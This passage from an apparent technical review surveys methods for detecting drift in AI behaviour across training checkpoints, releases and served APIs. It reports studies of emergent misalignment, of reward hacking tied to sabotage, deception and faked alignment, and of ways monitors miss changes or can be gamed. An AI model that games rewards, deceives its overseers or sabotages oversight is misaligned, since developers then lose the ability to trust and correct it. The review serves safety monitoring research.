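The model apparently was not planning bad answers and then concealing them, since fewer than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed how the model answers when it does not reason first. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. A third possibility is that reasoning pushes every version close to a perfect score, leaving little room for differences, but that could not explain most of a 30-point gap. Nobody has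 tested the first explanation by including reasoning in the harmful training data.

The result also depended on how Kaplan handled unfinished answers. The fine-tuned Qwen models often reached their token limit before answering. This happened at least once on 30% of questions for the model trained on correct advice and 40% for the one trained on harmful advice. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at the 75% dose. The drift may have been larger in the longest deliberations, in which case discarding them made the model look more stable. Any test that drops unfinished answers could have this problem.

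Measurements inside the model gave an earlier warning. At the 75% dose, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at the 100% dose. But training on correct advice had moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned, so an alarm based on this measure alone would also go off after harmless training. The measure is more useful for deciding which versions need closer behavioural testing.

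Turning reasoning on can improve one safety metric and worsen another for the same model. In Kaplan's tests, it raised the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B's share of aligned self-interest answers from 83% to 96%. In *One Model, Two Modes*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests that combined images and text to three unmodified models, including Qwen3.5-9B. Attacks succeeded 14 to 22 percentage points more often with reasoning on. Between 25% and 31% of the requests had a safe outcome in one mode and an unsafe one in the other.

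Results for text requests are mixed as well. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that reasoning raised the harmful-answer rate of three Qwen3 models by 3 to 11 points on 2,000 requests. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but mid-sized ones safer. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so model size may not be the only reason they disagree.

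A developer who changes the default amount of reasoning between releases could thus see a safety score shift by ten points or more in either direction without any change to the weights. The reasoning settings need to match across versions to isolate an update's effect on the model. Anthropic's published series mixes reasoning settings, which makes this a practical problem. Testing each version in both modes takes more runs, but it lets the developer separate a change in the model from a change in how people use it.

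### From two versions to a series of releases

Each of these experiments compares an altered version with a fixed baseline. None tests an alarm on a long sequence of releases, so none measures the time to false alarm or the detection delay a developer would experience over several years of updates. Richter and colleagues repeated their test as answers arrived, but always on the same pair of models.

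The choice of baseline matters when a model has a series of releases. Suppose each release lowers the share of aligned answers by 1 point, and the minimum detectable shift is 3 points. A developer who compares each release only with the one before it has about a 15% chance of detecting each drop. A comparison with the original version has an 80% chance of detecting the total drop by the third release. Small differences can also add up under Richter and colleagues' tolerance, ε. If each of ten releases is within ε of its predecessor, the tenth could be up to 10ε from the original version. A regulator should therefore compare each new release with both the version it originally certified and the previous release.

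Ordinary updates are also messier than planted changes because they alter style, length, refusals and skills all at once. Successive releases will almost always differ in some way, so a sequential test that can detect any difference will eventually flag nearly every release if its tolerance is zero. A one-sided test for more harmful answers, or a tolerance that reflects a meaningful amount of harm, would be more useful.

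The detection rates may not carry over to real updates. An 80% rate applies to the particular checkpoints Richter and colleagues produced, and different training would have made the changes easier or harder to find. The fine-tuning experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, though Kübler and colleagues' compression tests went up to 70 billion. No model or developer tried to hide the change in any of the experiments. Kübler and colleagues knew the right answer only for their reruns, where nothing had changed. For the compressed copies, they knew that the calculations differed but not how much accuracy was truly lost.

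The ten toxic checkpoints of each model came from one training run, so Richter and colleagues could have monitored them as a longer series to see when an alarm would have come. Instead, they compared each checkpoint separately with the original.

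## Controlled experiments: changes during training

In a single training run, the developer decides how often to save a checkpoint, can space the checkpoints evenly, and can later test any it skipped.

Much of the research on such series concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow harmful thing makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. In these experiments the researchers know when the harmful training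 starts but have to find out when the model's behaviour changes.

### When the misbehaviour starts

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each run lasted about 40 steps, with a checkpoint every four or five. In their test, the model completes each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times. They dated the onset by the last "safe" checkpoint, where the model trained on insecure code did not yet score significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

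Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so the timing in one run poorly predicts the timing in another.

In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. The model had already learned 93% of the coding task by then, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. Early stopping worked less well for training on reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared earlier and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of what it had learned.

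Other researchers have looked for a sudden change in the weights. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models through a minimal adapter, a small trainable addition to otherwise frozen weights. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the adapter learned its direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. The measure compares the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

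cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

This is −1 if training moves the vector in a straight line and approaches +1 if the vector reverses direction, so a spike marks a change of direction.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using risky financial advice. They found a spike around step 200, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. When they retrained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, no comparable spike appeared. A sharp turn in the weights therefore seems an unreliable sign of a change in behaviour.

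Rao and colleagues also found a sudden recovery that was largely an artefact of answer length. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further training on risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

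*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for gradual change. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss (the model's error on the fine-tuning data) fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment that rose smoothly as loss fell could look like a jump when plotted against training steps.

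### Comparing answers before and after each step

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a single score can compare all the answers. Arnold and Lörch (2025) locate a transition in this way. In outline, the analyst does the following for each candidate step:

1. Pool the answers from several checkpoints before the step, and from the same number after it.
2. Measure the distance between the two distributions of answers.
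3. Move to the next candidate. The step with the largest distance is the estimated change-point.

One simple distance is the total variation, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answers of type x before and after the step. Suppose 70% of answers before the step are detailed, 28% are brief and 2% are harmful, and the shares afterwards are 40%, 50% and 10%. The distance is ½(30 + 22 + 8), or 30 percentage points. If the analyst distinguishes only harmful answers from harmless ones, the distance is only 8 points, because most of the change is in style.

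The imbalance may be even greater in real fine-tuning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, Arnold and Lörch attributed only about 3% of the total change in behaviour to alignment, which degraded last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. An analyst who dated the safety change by the largest overall shift would therefore place it too early. It is better to rerun the comparison on harmfulness alone.

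Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the weights. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes this peak as an early-warning signal. But the only clear peak Rao and colleagues saw in their own runs was one they considered spurious.

The distance also needs a cutoff, because it can't be negative and random variation pushes it above zero even when the model hasn't changed. If an unchanged model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the harmful-answer rates in two batches of 50 answers will differ by about 5 percentage points on average. Trying many candidate steps requires a higher cutoff, as in any search for the date of a change. The analyst can find the cutoff by simulation.

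### When a gradual change looks abrupt

A sharp curve is weaker evidence of a sudden change than it appears. For example, Rao and colleagues used a judge to score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the scores at each checkpoint are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls by 10 points per checkpoint.

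| Checkpoint | Average score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 2% |
| 3 | 40 | 16% |
| 4 | 30 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 84% |

The misaligned share seems to rise sharply after the second checkpoint, although the average score falls at a constant rate. The threshold matters less if nearly every answer is either clearly acceptable or clearly malicious, because the average then changes with the misaligned share. A developer can check this by plotting the raw scores.

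Small samples can make a change seem to start late. Suppose the misaligned share rises steadily from 1% to 11% over 40 steps, and the developer compares each checkpoint with a control model that stays at 1%. The difference typically becomes significant around step 20 with 100 answers from each model and around step 4 with 1,000, although the rise began at step 0. A larger test could also move some of Schreiber and Goldstein's safe checkpoints earlier.

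Noise can also make runs appear to differ. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that stayed better aligned than another while learning the harmful task at least as well. The largest such gap in alignment shrank as they evaluated more answers, and they found no schedule that clearly avoided misalignment.

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely evaluators can date a change, even if they sample more answers at each checkpoint. If the share of misaligned answers is 2% at step 200 and 20% at step 300, the rise could have taken anywhere from one step to all 100. Even if the rise was abrupt and equally likely at any step in between, a guess of step 250 would be wrong by 25 steps on average and by up to 50.

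A developer who saved a checkpoint every 10 steps can narrow this down afterwards. They can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the rise, and repeat until they find the right 10-step interval, which takes at most four tests. A hundred answers per test are plenty to distinguish 2% from 20%. The search is reliable only if the misbehaviour doesn't come and go, so testing a few checkpoints outside the interval is also worthwhile. If storage allows, saving checkpoints often and testing only some of them is a sensible default.

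### Learning to cheat on rewards

Emergent misalignment can also arise without harmful examples. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit in a way that the grader wrongly counts as passing the tests.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave models information about reward hacks and trained them on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. They tracked the rate of hacking and ran six tests for misaligned behaviour such as sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack.

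This timing is useful for monitoring because hacking is much easier to measure than sabotage. A program can check every training attempt for known hacks, whereas misalignment tests need separate prompts and a judge. Suppose the hacking rate jumps from 0.1% to 2% of attempts. By the first-order rule, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm per million attempts would detect the jump after about 340 attempts. If a training step includes 500 attempts, the alarm would come within about one step, and the developer could then run the full misalignment tests. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the program recognizes the hack.

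However, hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to hack its rewards on real coding tasks, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Attempts to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result on open models have also produced hacking far more consistently than broad misalignment. An alarm on the hacking rate is therefore a reason to test further, while a stable rate is little evidence about misalignment from other causes.

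Developers have published some observations from their own training runs. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that over parts of their capability training, o3 and newer OpenAI models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or overseen. They did so in alignment tests, capability tests and games. This growing test awareness can distort a series of safety scores across checkpoints, as it can across versions.

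### Readings from inside the model

A developer can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built such a monitor for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It works in three stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model instructions that expressed or contradicted a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking. The average difference in activations defined a direction for that trait. They did this for seven traits.
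2. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.
3. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs converted the seven measurements into a predicted share of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% raised the alarm.

On three datasets not used for fitting, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous.

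The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs where misbehaviour passed 6%, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. This is expected, because the monitor predicts the current rate of misbehaviour and uses the same 6% limit. A monitor fitted to predict the rate 20 steps ahead might warn earlier, if the activations contain that information.

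The behavioural dates are also rough. Each checkpoint had only 72 answers, so five misaligned ones were enough to pass 6%. If all 72 answers can be scored, a model with a true rate of 4% has a 16% chance of passing the 6% limit, and one with a true rate of 8% has a 31% chance of staying below it. Given this sampling error and the 10-step spacing, a lead of a few steps can't be established in any single run.

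The monitor's main advantage is that it requires no written answers and no judge, so a developer can run it at every checkpoint and save the behavioural tests for checkpoints that look suspicious.

Some evidence suggests that other internal measures are more sensitive than behaviour. Wang and colleagues identified a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they associate with a toxic persona. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were malicious, while the misalignment score was still 0%. However, they compared models trained on different data mixtures, so the result doesn't show that the feature would rise before the misalignment score within one training run.

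Harmless training can also move activations a long way, as Kaplan found with correct medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by training models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Llama's activations moved 72% as far with the safe answers as with the dangerous ones, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished safe training from dangerous training. The monitor missed about 6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged about 1% of safe ones.

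*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the internal monitors it reviews, including this one, comes with a null test on an unchanged model. This monitor uses fixed prompts and doesn't sample answers, so its noise is probably small, but nobody has measured it.

Internal monitoring requires activations, frequent checkpoints and earlier runs with known rates of misbehaviour. Outside auditors often lack access to these, and an auditor who can only send prompts through an API has none of them.

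The monitor also needs recalibration when conditions change. A version fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's runs reduced the miss rate to 16%. In the main experiments, Nghiem and colleagues trained only small adapters. When they updated all the weights instead, most of the change in activations had already happened by the first checkpoint at step 10, and the monitor missed over a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

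It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable. This could be a problem for developers who build each release on the previous one, because a shift they missed earlier would become part of the baseline.

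## Observation: served models and successive releases

A developer can retest a saved checkpoint, but customers and outside auditors usually reach a model only through an API, and the provider can change what runs behind it without telling them. Sometimes the change is unintended. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Two incidents reportedly involved rogue employees, and the third a bad update.

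### Detecting unannounced changes

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the largest few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to monitor models cheaply. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, partly because the server processes requests in batches of varying size. They therefore average each token's log probability over many replies and compare two periods:

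S = (1/k) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and k is the number of tokens that appear in either.

In laboratory tests on 290 altered copies of five small open models, this statistic ranked altered copies above unaltered ones 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test using 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the statistic's clearest advantage is its lower cost. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's rates, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

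The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they computed S from two neighbouring windows of 24 replies. They flagged a change if S met two conditions:

- it was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 readings;
- it was above 1.0.

A limit of twelve standard deviations is far wider than Shewhart's three, but the combined monitoring time was nearly 43 years, or about 375,000 hourly readings. If the readings had been independent and normally distributed, a limit three standard deviations above the mean would have given about 500 false alarms. The actual readings were not independent, because neighbouring ones shared most of their replies.

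The second condition makes the live rule much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It requires an average shift of more than 1.0 in log probability, and a shift of 1.0 changes a token's probability by a factor of about 2.7. The live rule would probably miss many changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, which the laboratory method could detect.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were on open-weight models, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without a record of real changes, Chauvin and colleagues could not measure how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes the rule missed. They mention CUSUM as an alternative worth exploring. It would be better suited to gradual drift, where the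 difference from one day to the next is small.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this limitation by using prompts on which two answers are almost equally likely. If the model's raw scores for the two leading tokens differ by d, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

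1/(1 + exp(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature. In an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If a small update moves d from 0 to 0.05, the leading token's share rises only to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. On an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a wide margin, a low temperature produces the same answer before and after the update. The paper proves a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting almost any small change grows without limit at a tie and shrinks to zero elsewhere.

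Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the researchers send short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. To monitor a model, they send five of these prompts three times each and measure the total variation distance from earlier answers. In the laboratory, this was about as accurate as log probabilities. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method would cost $67 to do nearly as well.

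The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The provider Together AI confirms one of these in its public changelog, which records that on 29 January it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The researchers counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This guards against noise from so few answers, but it delays detection by at least four days and excludes shorter faults. The researchers had favoured cheap endpoints, so the rate may be lower for the most widely used models.

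### From an alarm to a safety test

Both methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. New hardware or software can shift the probabilities without making the answers more harmful. Chauvin and colleagues flagged one case in which the probabilities had stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them had changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

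A safety change can also leave responses to the monitoring prompts unchanged. If a provider loosened a classifier that screens only dangerous requests, the model would still respond to the prompt "x" as before. A provider could recognize the monitoring prompts and answer them consistently, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

The alarm is therefore most useful for deciding when to repeat a safety test. A customer who tests every month for a doubling from 1% to 2% needs about 27,600 answers a year. If changes were as frequent as in the log-probability study, the alarm would trigger about one such test a year. A few scheduled tests would still be sensible, because the alarm can't detect some safety changes.

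By the time the alarm comes, the customer may no longer be able to query the old version. They can then make a matched comparison only if they tested that version earlier and saved its answers. Saved scores alone are not enough, because the judge may have changed too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a repeated fairness audit, encountered disappearing models. By its second round, the provider still served only one of the four original models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, under the same name.

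A dated name does not guarantee stability either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same protocol on a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024. Its coupling measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros. A record of log probabilities from those weeks would have helped settle the question. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same snapshot between June and December 2025 and found no change.

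### Three faults in Claude's infrastructure

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows how long a fault can last even when the developer controls the whole system. In August and early September, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the cause was three separate faults in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes them:

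- the system sent some requests to the wrong servers;
- some outputs contained odd characters or broken code;
- the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

The decline began in early August. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September. Detection and diagnosis together therefore took about five weeks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

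The routing fault would have been hard for ordinary evaluations to detect because, even at its peak, it affected only 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose the model normally fails on 10% of tasks but fails on 20% when a request goes to the wrong server. The overall failure rate at the peak would be 11.6%. Detecting that rise would take about 5,900 answers from before the fault and another 5,900 from during it, compared with about 200 from each period if every request were affected. If only 1% of requests went to the wrong server, it would take about 1.4 million from each period. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would not detect the fault, however many answers it collected.

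The monitoring methods above would also struggle with such a fault. Of the 15 answers the text-only method collects each day, only two or three would come from the wrong servers. A developer can avoid this problem by recording which server produced each answer and comparing the servers. In the same example, about 200 answers from each group of servers would be enough to detect the fault. Customers can't do this because they don't know which server handled their request.

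In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for silent changes from the customer's side. They manually ran 25 programming prompts on several Claude models, three to five times each. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. However, identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of such a change. The study is more useful as an argument for testing high-risk tasks separately, because an overall score would have hidden the problems with structured data.

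### The same product at two dates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes between versions, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, so the code could not run as delivered. When the researchers removed the marks, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

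The first result matters to users whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, because that software did break. The result does not show that the model had become worse at programming. Chishti and colleagues cite the fall to 10% as drift without a version change, but the study compared two separately dated versions.

A change in default behavior also explains much of the study's most quoted result, that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all 1,000 composite. It would have scored almost 100% on a test with only composite numbers.

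People labelled GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's responses to 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer. GPT-4 answered 21 directly in March and 5 in June. With a popular jailbreak, its share of direct answers fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5 gave 2 direct answers in March and 8 in June. If its behaviour had not changed, those ten answers would split at least this unevenly between the two months about 10% of the time, so only GPT-4's change is well established.

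Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls this the closest published counterpart to its own null test. It adds that none of the deployed-model studies it reviews states the smallest change the study could have detected.

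A later study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a more worrying change under a single model name. It measured how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using another AI model to play the user in 20-turn conversations. The researchers tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with those the SpiralBench project had collected in August from the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as intense as protective behaviour such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

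GPT-4o's results stayed about level over the same period, so it serves as a control. A change in the judge, the simulated user or the test software would probably have affected both models. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the change precisely, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise. Two tests are too few to tell when in those two months the change happened, or whether there was more than one. The name ends in "latest" because OpenAI can point it at an updated model, so it had not promised stability, but an auditor who relied on the August result would have been badly wrong by October.

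Kirgis and colleagues found that API tests poorly predicted what people see on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, where the model referred users to outside help 40 times as often. API scores could therefore stay level over time while the product that most people use becomes less safe.

### Average gains that hide declines

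Large shifts between releases seem to be common. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. The average absolute shift was 8.0 percentage points, while a simple model of sampling noise predicts 2.2. That model treats the answers as independent, so the 2.2 figure is only a rough baseline. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, which suggests that a new generation is about as likely to lower a given score as to raise it.

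Results on individual questions can change a great deal even when the average hardly moves. In *Beyond the Mean*, Jon-Paul Cacioli asked each model 2,000 knowledge questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but Cacioli counted a reliable improvement on 306 questions and a reliable decline on 254. On half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by about nine or more, far more than chance would explain.

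In a permutation test, the number of declines did not exceed the limit of 299. The limit would also be about 299 if each of the 560 changes were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, so the test appears to check whether one direction is more common than the other, not whether the changes are real. The result therefore seems to be weaker evidence against the changes being real than it first appears.

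The result for Llama, whose accuracy rose by 1.6 points, is less certain. The paper gives the number of changed questions as 426 in some places and implies 591 in others. Its definition of a reliable change is also lenient. Cacioli borrows an index from clinical psychology that divides each change by a standard error and counts any result above 1.96 as reliable. Because the main analysis uses the same standard error for every question, a shift of two answers in ten is enough to count. If a model has an unchanged 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its score will shift by that much about half the time. An exact test for each question, such as one comparing two sets of ten answers, would avoid this problem.

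### Safety scores in one developer's system cards

The harmful-request results in Anthropic's system cards from June to September 2026 show how few comparable points a published safety series can contain. The four bare-API rates rise from 2.54% for Opus 4.8 to 3.06%, 3.66% and then 5.33% for Fable 5.1. But the Opus and Fable lines had different reasoning settings, so rates are comparable only within each line, which leaves two series of two points each. With two points, a reader can see a difference but can't tell a sudden jump from a steady trend.

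Suppose an analyst ignores the settings and draws a control chart. The first three rates have an average of 3.09% and a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so the upper limit is 4.77%. Fable 5.1 is well above it, but the analyst has estimated the limit from only three points. If all four rates were normally distributed around a constant level, the fourth would be at least this far from the average of the others about 7% of the time.

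The direct comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is stronger evidence. The September card reports both rates, which differ by 2.27 points, while the stated margins are mostly 0.1 or 0.2 points. The difference would be statistically significant unless errors specific to each model's test had a standard deviation above about 0.8 points.

The claude.ai series also breaks at the September card, where Fable 5's harmful-answer rate drops from 1.49% to 0.46%. Statisticians who compile price indexes face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods, and they link the old and new series through a period when both are available. Fable 5 alone is not enough to link the safety scores, because one model can't show whether to subtract the difference or scale by the ratio. For an older model that scored 3% on the June test, subtracting the 1.03-point difference would give 1.97% on the September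 test, while scaling by the ratio would give 0.93%. Anthropic could show which conversion fits better by running several older models with a wide range of scores on both versions of the test.

Anthropic's revisions to its tests on violence, elections and influence operations cause further breaks in the scores for those topics. An analyst who wants a long series would have to leave those topics out or obtain the old prompts.

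No one appears to have published results from applying CUSUM or Bayesian online change-point detection to a developer's safety scores across releases, probably partly because the series are so short. To detect a shift as large as the usual variation between releases, a CUSUM with one false alarm per hundred releases would take about six releases on average with a tuned threshold, or about nine by the first-order rule. A Bayesian analysis could start sooner, but with so few points its result would depend heavily on the assumed hazard rate.

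### A fitted break in a capability index

The closest published example concerns capability rather than safety. The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 break dates and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors.

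The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. The Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters, favoured two lines over one by a factor of 5.7. The date is very uncertain. Even with 17 data points and a near doubling of the slope, its 90% interval spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024.

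The factor of 5.7 probably overstates the evidence. The criterion counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching thousands of dates gives many chances to fit noise. Epoch also noted that it had not compared the break with smooth exponential growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. Three of the measures showed an acceleration. Across those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, although several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

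The break may instead reflect a separate, faster trend among reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, a few weeks after the end of the interval for the break. Epoch AI estimates that the record has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If there are two trends, a single line with a break gives a misleading date because it treats two kinds of model as one series. An analyst who pools safety scores from different product lines or reasoning settings could likewise attribute a change to a release that did not cause it.

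## Observation: incident records

Incident records cover real use, including failures that no tester thought to look for. But an incident database lists only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote up, and it doesn't show how much the systems were used.

### Three reasons for a rising count

The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

expected count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded.

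The expected number of incident reports is the product of the number of sessions, the failure rate, and the fraction of failures that users report. The failure rate is the risk parameter. Suppose an agent runs a million sessions a month, one session in 10,000 fails, and users report 5% of the failures. The expected count is 5 reports a month. It rises to 10 if any one of the three factors doubles, or if all three rise by about 26%. A change-point method that uses only the count can't distinguish these cases, however long the series is.

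Dividing the incident count by exposure corrects for growth in use but not for changes in reporting. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined database entries, lawsuits, account bans and other signs of trouble into an incident index, then divided it by an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose about 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so the ratio fell by 80%. The ratio would fall just as far with no gain in safety if failures became 80% less likely to reach a database or a court as AI became routine. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the main bias in the database entries. The series also has only three annual points, too few to look for a break.

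The number of harmful incidents can rise even as the risk per use falls. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chatbots in the US encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. Because few such conversations reach an incident database, they combined user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond. They estimated that between 2024 and 2025, conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Those shares come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so they probably overstate the rate in ordinary ones.

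Estimated monthly harm rose and then fell abruptly, although the annual totals show only a rise. The estimate assumes a harmful share of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after OpenAI released GPT-5), and 8% from October. On those assumptions, chatbots gave about 130,000 harmful responses in December 2025, about as many as in January 2024.

### How PELT divides a series

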